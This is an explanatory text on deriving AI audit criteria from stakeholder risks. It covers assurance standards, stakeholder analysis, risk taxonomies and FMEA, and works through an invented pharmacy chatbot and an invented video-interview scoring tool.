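# Deriving audit criteria from the risks AI systems pose to stakeholders

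## What is an audit criterion, and why does an AI audit need one?

An AI audit is an independent, evidence-based examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. An audit criterion is a condition that an auditor can judge met or not met from evidence. Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines. "The chatbot must be safe" is not a criterion, because two careful auditors could read the same conversations and disagree about whether it was met. "Across 500 test questions about dosage, the chatbot never recommends more than the maximum dose on the package leaflet" comes much closer to being one.

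Deriving criteria from risks means starting with the people a system could hurt and working towards conditions that an auditor can check. A verdict of "compliant" is only as informative as the conditions behind it, so an auditor who carefully checks badly chosen conditions can still certify a dangerous system.

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) point out that the word "audit" has come to cover journalists' tests of AI systems from the outside, reviews by a company's own staff, and examinations by independent firms with access to the system. Their proposal concerns the last kind, as does most of what follows.

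### The parties

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for professional accountants, published *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* in 2013 as the international standard for assurance work on anything other than past financial accounts. Under this standard, every engagement has at least three parties: someone responsible for the thing under examination, a practitioner who examines it, and users who will rely on the conclusion. In an AI audit, the responsible party is usually the auditee, the organisation whose system or practices the auditor examines. Here that could be the pharmacy chain or the software company that sold it the chatbot. The users may be regulators, business customers, insurers or patients. They hope to get assurance, which is justified confidence in something they cannot check for themselves.

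"Stakeholder" is a wider term that covers anyone who can affect an AI system or be affected by it, including people who never use it. For example, a small child whose father follows the chatbot's advice is a stakeholder, even though the child will never read an audit report.

Who writes the criteria also matters. Lam and colleagues, who all work for a company that sells AI audits, concede that little prevents an auditor from making its audits easy to pass to win clients. Accountants call the result opinion shopping, where the auditee looks for the auditor most likely to approve. The IAASB counts it in an engagement's favour if the intended users chose the criteria or helped choose them.

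Lam and colleagues consider an auditor independent if it has no contract with the auditee, or if the auditee pays for the audit under rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. A company's own audit team meets neither condition. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) grant that internal audits help developers improve their systems, but note that outsiders do not find the audits credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

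### Impact assessments, benchmarks and red-teaming

Several other activities resemble audits and often feed into them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two of them, evaluation and verification, from auditing. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that operates it. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true. An audit may involve both, and its purpose is to provide assurance.

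An impact assessment is an open-ended study of a system's possible effects that produces findings and priorities rather than a verdict. For the pharmacy, it might reveal that parents consult the chatbot at night about feverish infants, a use nobody had in mind when the pharmacy bought it. An auditor would probably miss this use unless a criterion already covered it. Lam and colleagues distinguish audits from assessments by their outcome, since an external audit must reach a determination, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on.

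*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that examine how the parts of a system work together and with their surroundings. It separates risk exploration, which identifies what might go wrong, from risk determination, which establishes whether a suspected risk is real and how serious it is. Both were called audits, and only 34.5% of the documents produced a pass, a fail or some other categorical outcome.

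A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot scores 92% on a benchmark of medical examination questions. That score becomes part of an audit only when someone has decided what score is enough for a pharmacy and whether examination questions resemble what customers type. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. This can prove that a failure is possible, but a red team that finds nothing may not have tried the right thing. Auditors can use both benchmark scores and red-teaming results as evidence. AI developers also separate testing from auditing. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, covers outside testing of advanced models and expressly excludes broader auditing and assessments of regulatory compliance.

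### Conditions that must hold together

Lam and colleagues propose a criterion audit, an independent external evaluation in which an auditor uses criteria to determine whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a normative framework. The framework is the law, standard or set of principles that gives the criteria their authority. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) lists technical specifications, legal requirements and voluntary ethics principles as possible baselines.

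The audit criteria themselves are "verifiable or observable conditions that must be jointly satisfied" for the system to count as compliant. If C₁ to Cₙ are the criteria and S is the system, then:

S complies ⇔ C₁(S) and C₂(S) and … and Cₙ(S)

Because "and" joins the conditions, a system that fails one of them fails the audit, however well it does on the others. A chatbot with excellent privacy protection still fails if it recommends overdoses. Conversely, a system that meets every condition counts as compliant, even if the writer of the criteria forgot the most important one.

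Lam and colleagues add that the conditions must let an auditor form an unambiguous opinion from evidence obtainable during the audit. Even a clear criterion about a supplier's training data can be useless if the supplier will not share its records. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) has a similar requirement for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions. The policy, scope, records and decision rule must be fixed before the check begins, so that the parties cannot adjust the rule after seeing the result, and the auditor must be able to obtain the records.

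### Five qualities of a usable criterion

ISAE 3000 sets out five characteristics of suitable criteria. If the criteria for a proposed engagement lack them and the client will not make changes, the practitioner must normally refuse to take it on as an assurance engagement.

Relevance means that the criteria yield information that helps the audit's users make decisions. "The chatbot replies within two seconds" is irrelevant to a health regulator worried about overdoses. Completeness means that the criteria omit nothing that could reasonably be expected to change those decisions, so a set that covers only adult doses is incomplete if parents also use the chatbot for their children.

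A criterion is reliable if different practitioners applying it in similar circumstances reach reasonably consistent results. "Answers are appropriate to the customer's situation" is too vague to be reliable, and the IAASB rules out vague descriptions of expectations as criteria. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, suggests that a legal text is probably too vague to serve as a criterion if two materially different presentations of the same subject could both count as "properly prepared" under it.

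Neutral criteria produce information free from bias. "At least 95% of answers are correct on questions that the vendor selects" is not neutral, because the vendor can pick questions it knows the chatbot handles well. Finally, the users have to be able to understand the result. Expected calibration error measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The criterion "Expected calibration error is below 0.05" may be precise and repeatable, but a pharmacist who reads it in a report will have little idea what it implies for customers.

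A criterion can do well on one quality and badly on another, and the IAASB leaves the relative importance of these qualities to professional judgement. Measuring something precisely also does not show that it is worth measuring. ICAEW gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one person might measure by the number of complaints resolved and another by the number of repeat purchases. Both can be counted, but they may lead to different conclusions about how satisfied customers are.

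ISAE 3000 also allows a practitioner to examine a single aspect of a subject if suitable criteria exist only for that aspect, though the report may need to make clear that it does not cover the whole. An auditor could therefore report on the chatbot's dosage errors without waiting for agreement on how to audit its "trustworthiness".

### The model from financial auditing

Most of this framework comes from accounting. A company prepares its financial statements, and an outside auditor gathers evidence about them and gives an opinion on whether they are free from material misstatement. Investors and lenders who have never seen the company's books can then act on that opinion. Lam and colleagues want AI audits to do the same for people who depend on algorithms they cannot inspect.

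ForHumanity, a non-profit organisation founded in 2016, first wrote about independent audits of AI systems in 2017 and has mainly worked on them since. Its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (2023) describes how it adapts the financial audit model. It studies how the rules of financial audit reduce risk and create public trust, then identifies the risks of AI systems and develops rules to treat them. Next, it drafts criteria that target these risks and are binary, meaning that an auditee either complies or does not. Finally, it builds the surrounding institutions, with trained auditors, accredited certification bodies and a ban on firms auditing clients they have advised on how to pass.

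The requirement that criteria be binary dates from the programme's early years. *Implementing Guidelines for Governance, Oversight of AI, and Automation* (Carrier, 2019) defines "auditable" as binary and excludes from the audit any rule that cannot take that form. Carrier, who founded ForHumanity, expected many grey areas and proposed either breaking the issue into binary parts or requiring disclosure, since a company either has or has not disclosed something. The manual later allowed for degrees of obligation by sorting criteria into "shall", "should" and "may". ForHumanity does not sell audits, which removes one conflict of interest, although it earns money by licensing its criteria to firms that do.

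In discussing the analogy with financial auditing, Carrier credits the accounting principles still in use to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which the major American accounting firms formed in 1973. But US securities law had introduced audited accounts for listed companies in the 1930s, and the profession went on writing rules for decades. Even so, financial auditors working at scale could start from shared bookkeeping conventions and a common unit, money. Today they apply detailed accounting rules that others have already agreed on.

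AI has few such rules. Davis and colleagues counted more than 28 auditing approaches in their 58 documents, aimed at 33 different qualities. Fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. That figure describes research better than it describes the certification market, because the searches date from November 2024, the review left out standards from the two main technical standards bodies, and about two thirds of the documents propose an audit method instead of applying one. But Brundage and colleagues, writing about the most advanced AI developers in 2026, still treat a meaningful set of safety and security standards as something that "needs to be" there before auditing can work.

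Financial auditors choose among four types of opinion, each with a defined meaning. They issue one of these, the disclaimer, when they cannot reach an opinion, and they explain why. Lam and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent set of opinions for AI audits. An AI auditor may therefore have to help write the rules, apply them and explain what a pass means, while competing for clients.

### Criteria from law and criteria from risk

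An audit criterion can come from the wording of a law or from an analysis of what could go wrong. If a law requires businesses to tell customers when they are talking to a machine, it leads almost directly to the criterion that the notice appears before the chatbot's first answer. A criterion about medicine doses for infants comes from analysis, because someone has to notice that parents ask the chatbot about them and that an error could kill.

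Criteria prescribed by law have authority, and the IAASB presumes they are suitable unless something indicates otherwise. It presumes the same of criteria from recognised expert bodies that follow a transparent process, if the criteria are relevant to what the users need to know. The presumption does not cover criteria designed for a single engagement. Ideally, the users or the client acknowledge that these are suitable. They are unsuitable if the resulting report would mislead. An auditor who relies on the law alone also takes on its faults. Lam and colleagues warn that an audit becomes a checklist if its requirements are too restrictive, and has little power to change anything if they are too broad.

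Real schemes usually draw on both law and risk analysis, because legal texts are often too general to test and a risk analysis obliges nobody to act until a law, a contract or a certification scheme adopts its conclusions. Where the law is too general, ICAEW's remedy is for management to write a "basis of preparation" that explains how it has applied the law to its own organisation and why. Doing this sensibly requires some view of the risks, and the auditor has good reason to check the document for neutrality because the auditee writes it. The EU's AI Act combines the two sources by requiring a risk management system for high-risk AI.

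The mandatory criteria in ForHumanity's schemes can rest on a legal requirement or on the need to protect individuals from a risk. Lam and colleagues wrote fourteen criteria for New York City's law on hiring tools. Eight cover the statistical comparison that the law explicitly requires. The other six cover governance and risk assessment, which they regard as prerequisites for doing the comparison rigorously. These additions seem sensible, but an auditee that failed only on those six could fairly object that the law never mentions them, so a careful scheme records where each criterion comes from.

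### From a stakeholder to a verdict

Harm is damage to a person's health, safety, rights, opportunities or other interests. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a risk is a possible harm together with its probability and severity. To test for a risk, an assessor needs a mechanism, which is a concrete way the risk could occur in the system. For example, the chatbot might quote the adult dose because the parent mentioned the child's age several messages earlier. A control is a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent, reduce or detect the harm, such as a filter that sends every question about children to a human pharmacist.

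A metric is a quantity computed from test results. The pass mark is the metric value or grade that separates meeting a criterion from failing it. For the pharmacy, the whole chain might look like this.

| Step | The invented pharmacy chatbot |
|---|---|
| Stakeholder | A small child whose parent consults the chatbot |
| Harm | Poisoning by an overdose |
| Risk | The chatbot quotes an adult dose for a child: probably rare, possibly fatal |
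| Requirement | The chatbot gives no doses for children and refers the parent to a pharmacist |
| Test | 300 conversations in which a parent mentions a child's age at different points |
| Pass mark | A dose appears in none of the 300 |
| Evidence | Full transcripts, from the version of the chatbot that customers use |
| Verdict | Criterion met or not met |

Every row involves a choice that someone could have made differently. The assessor might have started with elderly customers, or whoever wrote the requirement might have allowed doses for children over twelve. A chatbot that meets the criterion still carries residual risk, which is the risk that remains after controls are in place. For example, a parent may write "my little one" and never give an age.

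## How do assessors find out whom an AI system can harm?

The chain for the pharmacy chatbot began with a small child, and every later step followed from that choice. If the assessor had thought only of the pharmacy's customers, nobody would have tested doses for children. Assessors find this starting point through stakeholder analysis, which lists the people a system can affect, the interests each of them has at stake, and the features of the system that affect those interests.

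A hypothetical employer buys a tool for scoring recorded video interviews. Applicants answer questions on camera at home, and the software decides when each answer has ended and gives recruiters a score from 0 to 100. If asked who uses the tool, the employer would name its recruiters, the hiring managers and perhaps the IT department. That list leaves out the applicants, who can lose a job offer because of a bad score.

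### From a use to a list of people

Assessors start with how people use a system, because whom it affects depends on that use. Brown, Davidovic and Hasan, in *The algorithm audit* (2021), suggest asking what the system is for, who deploys it, whether a person or the software acts on its output, and what harms already occur when humans make the same decision. They note that technically identical algorithms can get very different audit results in different settings. For instance, the way a loan officer uses an algorithm's score for an applicant may do more harm than any statistical bias in the score.

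The interview tool might be intended to rank recordings so that recruiters watch the most promising ones first. A foreseeable misuse is that a recruiter with 400 recordings and one free afternoon rejects everyone who scores below 60 without watching their recordings. A mistakenly low score would then end an application, whereas under the intended use it would only delay it.

The assessor can then sort people by their relation to the system. Recruiters operate the tool, and it judges applicants. It also affects people in neither group, such as a flatmate whose voice ends up in a recording, or a team that stays understaffed because the best applicant never got through. Brown and colleagues do the same for software that grades students' essays, and their list includes students, parents, teachers, the school, the vendor, any regulator and society at large.

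ForHumanity's 2025 draft guide, *Identifying and Engaging with Stakeholders for an AI (AAA) System Project*, arranges stakeholders in five rings around the company that builds the system. The development team is in the innermost ring, the rest of the company is in the second, and its customers, suppliers and regulators are in the third. The fourth ring holds people whom the system affects directly, including future employees of the company's customers, and the outermost holds society and the environment. Influence over the design decreases with each ring, so job applicants, who belong in the fourth, have much less of it than the vendor's programmers. ForHumanity also recommends treating a company's own list of stakeholders as "always open", because people can identify their own stake and the company's staff will mostly think of what they already know.

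These rings sort people by role, so an applicant who stammers is listed only as an applicant. Brown and colleagues warn that the same algorithm can affect members of one category very differently. They want assessors to name subgroups, such as digital passport users who wear a hijab, and say that such differences often follow race, ethnicity, gender, religion or sexual orientation. Their list omits disability, which shows how easily careful people can leave a group out.

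### Matching interests to features

An assessor could divide applicants by age, accent, disability, internet connection and much else, and needs some way to decide which divisions matter. They can do this partly by considering the applicants' interests and the system's features together.

Brown and colleagues use a relevancy matrix. The assessor lists each stakeholder's interests, such as privacy or fair treatment, and asks how much poor performance on each of thirteen features of the system could threaten each interest. The features fall under bias, effectiveness, transparency, direct impacts, and security and access. Brown and colleagues call them "metrics", although an assessor may describe them in words as well as numbers. They illustrate the matrix with two interests of a student whose essays are graded by an imaginary algorithm.

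| Student's interest | Relevance of societal bias | Relevance of transparency about data use and collection |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Low | High |
| Non-discrimination | High | Medium |

Bias against poorer students has little effect on their privacy, but whether students know what happens to their data affects it a great deal. The "medium" reflects the possibility that the vendor uses students' data to update the algorithm, which could compound an existing bias.

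The assessor separately examines how well the system does on each feature. If P(m) is its performance on feature m, and R(i, m) is the relevance of that feature to interest i, the pairs that need attention are those for which:

P(m) is low and R(i, m) is high

Severe bias in a grader would raise concerns about discrimination but not about privacy. Regulators can limit their review to the interests they have authority to protect, while a company managing its own risks should look into every case where a flaw threatens someone's interests.

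Brown and colleagues want assessors to judge relevance from the context alone, without regard to the test results. Different teams can then work in parallel, reuse the analysis for similar systems and catch circular reasoning. This separation also makes it harder for an assessor to dismiss a feature as unimportant after seeing a bad result.

They call their framework a sketch that needs further development. Their example is a made-up essay grader, which cannot show that the matrix finds harms an ordinary discussion would miss. They also acknowledge that two of the thirteen features fit the matrix poorly, because nobody can assess a system's potential for misuse, or whether its use infringes someone's rights, without already considering the stakeholders' interests.

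Averages can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the invented employer, ten of them stammer, and the tool misjudges the end of an answer only for those ten. It is right for 99% of applicants, so P(m) looks excellent and the matrix shows no problem. The matrix shows the harm only if someone has already given applicants who stammer their own rows and measured the tool's performance for them separately.

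### From the system back to the people

In *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments* (2022), Hasan, Brown and colleagues draw on four years of ethical risk assessments for clients in several industries. In the first of two stages, they collect possible harms as broadly as they can from academic research, press reports and conversations with customers, end users, developers and support staff. They wait until later to judge how serious or likely each harm is, which reduces the risk of overlooking something significant.

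In the second stage they group the harms by the feature of the product that mainly drives them, and ask whether the product could do without that feature. They then estimate an expected risk for each type of harm:

expected risk = magnitude of the harm × likelihood of the harm

Assessors make the same estimate for the closest alternative without AI. For the interview tool, that might be a telephone call with a recruiter, who may be impatient with applicants who stammer. The comparison shows which risks the tool adds and which it carries over from existing practice.

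Multiplying a harm by its likelihood can understate the risk to a small group, since a harm that affects ten applicants in a thousand has a low likelihood across all of them. Hasan and colleagues argue that even if driverless cars hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, an assessor should treat the remaining collisions as significant if they disproportionately affect people of colour or particular neighbourhoods.

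Their most useful advice for finding overlooked people is to reason backwards from a weakness in the system. If a driverless car is poor at recognising small bodies, the assessor should think of children. If a police face recognition system relies on a mugshot database that mostly shows people of colour, then people of colour are the group it is most likely to treat unfairly.

The same reasoning works for the interview tool. Suppose its software treats a silence as the end of an answer. People who stammer may fall silent for several seconds in the middle of an answer while they try to get a word out. Applicants speaking a second language may stop to search for a word, and a poor connection can silence anyone. The assessor now has a reason to name these groups, which the list of users could not have provided.

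It also helps to examine the assumptions that justify using a tool. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, developed a different matrix to do this for hiring tools. Here the vendor assumes that silence means an applicant has finished, and perhaps that a fluent answer comes from a capable worker.

Once applicants who stammer have their own rows, part of the relevancy matrix might look like this.

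| Interest of an applicant who stammers | Correct detection of the end of an answer | Clear information about how the tool works |
|---|---|---|
| A fair chance at the job | High: the tool may score half an answer | High: an applicant who does not know about the cut-off cannot ask for another format |
| Control over who learns of the stammer | Low | Medium: the applicant needs to know whether disclosing it would help |

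A general checklist might not have led assessors to consider applicants who stammer. *Auditing AI systems in practice*, a collection of checklists for AI and privacy specialists, includes the 86 question cards from the PLOT4ai project. One card covers whether people with disabilities can use the system's interface, with a recommendation to test it with them. An applicant who stammers can probably use the interface, so this card might not reveal the problem. Another card, on whom the data under-represents, is more relevant, but assessors would still have to think of speech.

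### What affected people add

Hasan and colleagues recommend interviewing job applicants because they may reveal concerns that are not obvious to anyone else. Recruiters are worth interviewing too, since their training and the way scores appear on screen affect how they interpret the scores. In the invented case, an applicant might report that the next question appeared while she was still trying to finish a word. She might add that she said nothing because she did not want to seem difficult, so the employer would have no complaint on file.

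They also report that harms to users often came from misunderstandings that clear communication could have prevented. An accuracy test would not detect such harms. This is testimony from professional assessors, and it does not measure how many more harms an assessor finds by talking to those affected. Confidentiality agreements oblige these assessors to use examples other than their own cases, so readers cannot check the original evidence.

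For its report on assessing high-risk AI, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed AI experts and organisations that supply or use AI systems in five EU countries. It also held interviews and focus groups with people whose rights are at stake. These groups know different things about a system. A developer may know that an interview tool waits for a silence, while an applicant knows what it is like when the wait is too short.

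### Who must be consulted, and what an auditor can read afterwards

Organisations can follow several published procedures to identify whom an AI system can harm. These procedures differ in how strongly they require anyone to listen to stakeholders and in what they leave for an auditor.

ISO and IEC, the two main international bodies for technical standards, published ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*, in 2025. It guides organisations that develop, provide or use AI, and its structure resembles the steps above. The documentation has separate entries for intended uses, unintended uses, parties whom the system affects directly and other interested parties. It also records benefits and harms, system failures, foreseeable misuse and the measures taken in response. The standard also covers approval of the assessment and later reviews.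 An auditor could see from this documentation whether the employer considered anyone other than "applicants". However, the standard is guidance, so it does not by itself oblige an employer to speak to any of these parties.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system will affect fundamental rights before they deploy it. The duty applies to public bodies and private providers of public services for most kinds of high-risk AI, and to any organisation that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment describes how and how often the organisation will use the system, which categories of people it is likely to affect, what could harm them, how humans will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong. The Act classes AI for selecting job applicants as high-risk, so a city council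 that bought the invented interview tool would have to carry out this assessment, but a private employer that provides no public services would not.

Even the council would have no clear duty to interview applicants. *Proposing PaFRIA*, which proposes a participatory method for these assessments, notes that involving stakeholders is a suggestion in one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede the binding articles. The EU AI Act (2024) does require the deployer to notify the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, of the results and to submit a completed template. A private auditor would normally have to ask the deployer for the full document.

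In 2026 the EU amended the Act, keeping these assessments but postponing the duties for this group of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of European digital rights groups, welcomes the decision to keep the assessments. It objects to a provision that lets deployers refer to their data protection impact assessment, an existing duty under EU privacy law, where it covers the same ground. EDRi fears that some deployers will declare that it covers everything. It says that a good data protection assessment should consider all fundamental rights, but that most organisations concentrate on data security. The council might therefore check that it stores its recordings safely and deletes them on time, but never ask whether the tool lets applicants finish their sentences. EDRi hoped that the official template, still to come in June 2026, would clarify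 how the two assessments relate.

In November 2024, the AI committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (HUDERIA). Public bodies and companies can use it to assess risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, though the Council of Europe describes it as non-binding guidance. An assessor first maps the system's context, design and deployment, considers whether AI is suitable at all, and identifies people the system could affect. A separate engagement process then brings their views into the assessment of risks and impacts. DataGuidance, a regulatory information service, summarises this engagement as something to do "as appropriate", which gives the organisation much discretion. According to the *HUDERIA Model* (2026), published by the Council of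 Europe, representatives of Council of Europe member states approved detailed resources for the mapping step in February 2026.

| Procedure | Force | Whose views it seeks | What an auditor can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForHumanity's draft guide | Voluntary | A diverse range of stakeholders, with priorities if resources are short | A list of stakeholders with their interests and influence |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Voluntary guidance | It covers directly affected and other interested parties, without a legal duty to consult them | A documented assessment, with its approval and reviews |
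| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Binding on certain deployers | A recital suggests involving stakeholders | A completed template, which also goes to the regulator |
| HUDERIA, from the Council of Europe | Non-binding guidance | Potentially affected people, as appropriate | The map of the system's context and the resulting risk assessment |

None of these procedures requires the hypothetical private employer to talk to any applicants. A contract or certification scheme could require this by adopting one of them, and an auditor would then need a criterion for assessing the consultation.

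### Cost, representation and sincerity

Consultation takes time and money, and a small vendor may have little of either. HUDERIA therefore includes a triage step to direct most of the effort to systems with significant risks. ForHumanity would like companies to engage all stakeholders equally but accepts that they will have to prioritize some. Assessors can also target their interviews better by first reading press reports and talking to support staff, as Hasan and colleagues do.

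These shortcuts work only if the quick first look is a good one, because assessors cannot prioritize a group they have not noticed. ForHumanity's guide includes a common planning tool that sorts stakeholders by their power over a project and their interest in it. Its version improves on the usual one because companies are told to "actively engage" people with little power and much interest, not merely keep them informed. Companies need only monitor people with little of either. But an applicant who does not know that software scores her interview cannot show interest in it, so she may only be monitored. Ranking people by the harm they might suffer, as Hasan and colleagues do, is safer.

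Another objection is that the few people who turn up cannot represent everyone else. ForHumanity proposes proportional representation as a minimum, so that a group making up 1% of stakeholders also makes up 1% of those consulted. On a panel of 20 people, that amounts to a fifth of a person. If the employer picked its panel at random, the chance of including at least one member of such a group would be:

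1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The employer would need a panel of 299 people to have a 95% chance of including someone who stammers. It would do much better to invite several people who stammer. ForHumanity says that a group may need more than its proportional share of places when stakeholders help to design a system.

The objection also confuses discovering a harm with measuring how often it occurs. One applicant is enough to reveal that the tool cuts people off, but finding out how often it does so requires systematic testing, which a panel of volunteers cannot replace. The employer also should not assume that one person who stammers speaks for everyone who does, since some may want a longer time limit and others a human interviewer.

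The most damaging complaint about consultation is that organisations do it for show. Skoric, Ghebreab and Sileno warn in *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI* that vested interests can bias an assessment and that organisations may sideline unwelcome results. To judge whether an impact assessment is meaningful, they propose asking whether outside stakeholders can comment on the findings, whether the organisation tells them what became of their input, and whether it can abandon the system if the harm is too great. ECNL's *A framework for AI systems that truly serve the communities they affect* advises organisations to consult people when they can still influence the product, and to tell them openly what the budget and the scope for changes are.

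An auditor can check much of this from dated interview notes, a list of the changes that followed, and the reasons for rejecting other suggestions. If the employer first interviewed applicants about the tool a month after signing a three-year contract for it, the auditor has good reason to doubt that their answers could have changed anything.

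## How is a broad concern narrowed to a risk that can be audited?

After interviewing applicants, the assessor of the hypothetical interview tool might write down "unfair to people who stammer". An auditor cannot test that yet because it does not specify what the tool does to these applicants, when, or what they lose as a result. Other concerns may also belong on the list.

### What a list of risks offers

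A risk taxonomy is a list of risks sorted into categories. An assessor can use one to check for missed risks, because other people's categories may include a risk that nobody raised in interviews. For example, an assessor preoccupied with stammering might see "privacy" and remember that the recordings show the inside of applicants' homes.

A taxonomy can also give auditors a shared vocabulary. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) points out that "privacy" can mean that a model does not leak personal details from its training data, or that people are free from government surveillance. So two auditors who report that they "covered privacy" may have tested different things.

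By March 2026, Slattery and colleagues had extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents, though the number of different risks is smaller because a risk found in two documents is entered twice. The online version of their repository, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, links each entry to its source, with quotations and page numbers. On average, the existing lists covered only 8 of the repository's 24 subdomains, and the broadest covered 20, so an auditor who relies on a single list will probably miss some risks.

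*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) bases its risk taxonomy only on written policies, eight from governments and 16 from nine AI developers, which its researchers analyzed line by line. The taxonomy helps auditors show where a criterion comes from, and *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) builds a safety benchmark on it. But a rule against something does not prove that it harms anyone. For example, some categories reflect Chinese restrictions on "subverting state power", which the researchers themselves describe as censorship.

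In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a much shorter list, with twelve areas, in its profile of generative AI risks. An organisation can discuss all twelve in one meeting.

| Taxonomy | Size | How it organises risks | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | 1,725 entries, 7 domains, 24 subdomains | By type of harm or hazard, and separately by who or what causes the risk, whether intentionally, and when | To collect and compare existing lists |
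| AIR 2024 | 314 categories, grouped into 45, then 16, then 4 | By what laws and company policies restrict | To give safety evaluations a common language across jurisdictions |
| NIST's generative AI profile | 12 risk areas | By what can go wrong with generative AI | To help organisations manage these risks |

These lists are a poor guide to what an auditor should test first because Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is, or how risks interact. They also have not tested whether independent users would put the same new risk in the same category, so it is unclear how well the categories work as a shared vocabulary.

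### Harm, mechanism and cause

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) argues that most lists of AI risks mix harms, mechanisms and root causes. A list may put "discriminatory outcomes", which is a harm, next to "dataset bias", a mechanism through which that harm appears, and "lack of team diversity", a root cause. A test designer has to separate them because the harm determines what to measure, the mechanism shows where to look for the harm, and the cause suggests what to repair.

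The paper's entry on disparate impact shows how this works. The risk is that a system produces systematically different, typically worse, outcomes for members of protected groups. The entry lists four mechanisms for this risk, each of which could appear in the interview tool.

| Mechanism in the Eticas entry | How it might appear in the invented tool |
|---|---|
| Accessibility barriers | Applicants have no way to ask for more time |
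| Worse quality of service for some groups | The tool cuts off applicants who stammer more often than others |
| Compounded disadvantage where characteristics intersect | It most often cuts off people who stammer and are also older |
| Uneven allocation of opportunities | Fewer applicants who stammer reach the second round |

Each row requires different evidence. An auditor can look for accessibility barriers by going through the interview as an applicant would, but needs records of recruiters' decisions to find out who reached the second round.

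Suppose the item on the list had read only "unrepresentative training data". The auditor could tick it after confirming that the vendor's recordings include people who stammer. The software might still end every answer after three seconds of silence, because a programmer had set that limit by hand.

The boundaries between causes, mechanisms and harms are less clear than Galdon Clavell and colleagues suggest. They give unrepresentative training data as an example of a cause, then call "dataset bias" a mechanism. Their fourth mechanism for disparate impact, uneven allocation of opportunities, also looks much like the harm itself. Some disagreement about these labels is acceptable, as long as everyone on the same audit uses them the same way.

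Eticas also has a practical rule for how far to narrow a risk. It splits a risk if assessing it would take two different methods, and merges two risks if auditors would always test them together. The rule currently gives 70 subcategories, and a comprehensive audit typically covers ten to thirty of them. Eticas based the rule on its experience with more than fifty AI systems. It sells audits and publishes the mechanisms for only a few worked examples, so outsiders cannot check how well the rule works elsewhere.

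### From a hazard to a harm

An auditor who knows the mechanism knows where to look, but someone still has to explain how that mechanism leads to a person's loss. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard (prEN 18228), breaks this explanation into four steps. The European standards bodies circulated the draft in May 2026 to support the AI Act's risk management requirement. The German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was open for comment until 11 November, and the text may still change.

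| Step | Meaning | The invented interview tool |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The software reads a pause as the end of an answer |
| Risk scenario | A course of events that brings someone into contact with the hazard | An applicant who stammers gets stuck on a word for four seconds |
| Hazardous situation | A circumstance that exposes people to the hazard | The software cuts off her answer and scores the first half |
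| Harm | Damage to health, or interference with a fundamental right | A recruiter rejects her without hearing what she had to say |

The chain can break at any point. A longer time limit might prevent the cut-off, a button for resuming the answer might undo it, and a recruiter who watches the recording might notice it. Writing out the steps also shows where a control could work and where an auditor could look for evidence that it works.

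The draft follows the tradition of product safety but also covers fundamental rights, which no other standards in this family of EU product rules have had to do, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). This changes what counts as harm because, as *AI Risk Management* specifies, someone can interfere with a right without causing any detriment, for example by looking at another person's data without consent. By the same reasoning, the tool may have wronged an applicant whom it cut off because of her stammer even if she got the job, and an auditor who counted only rejections would miss her case.

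The draft also excludes risks to the organisation itself. Companies often use "risk" in a wider sense, and *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) notes that ISO's general vocabulary focuses on an organisation's objectives and includes positive effects. The invented employer's risk register might therefore list "discrimination lawsuit" and "bad press" but no harm to applicants. An auditor can still use the register by asking who would sue and why.

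### Going through the parts

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an engineering method for finding hazards by examining a system part by part. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) adapted it to AI in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, which describes a procedure for a company's staff to audit its own AI systems. The audit team begins the analysis while mapping the system and the people involved, uses it to decide what to test, and returns to it after the tests.

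For each part of the system, the team writes down what the part should do, how it could fail, what could cause the failure and whom it would affect. In the traditional version of FMEA, the team then rates severity (S), frequency of occurrence (O) and difficulty of detection (D) from 1 to 10. A 10 for detection means that nobody is likely to notice the failure in time. Multiplying the ratings gives a risk priority number:

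RPN = S × O × D

Part of the analysis for the invented interview tool might look like this.

| Part | Failure | Effect | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-answer detector | Reads a pause as the end | The tool scores half an answer | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
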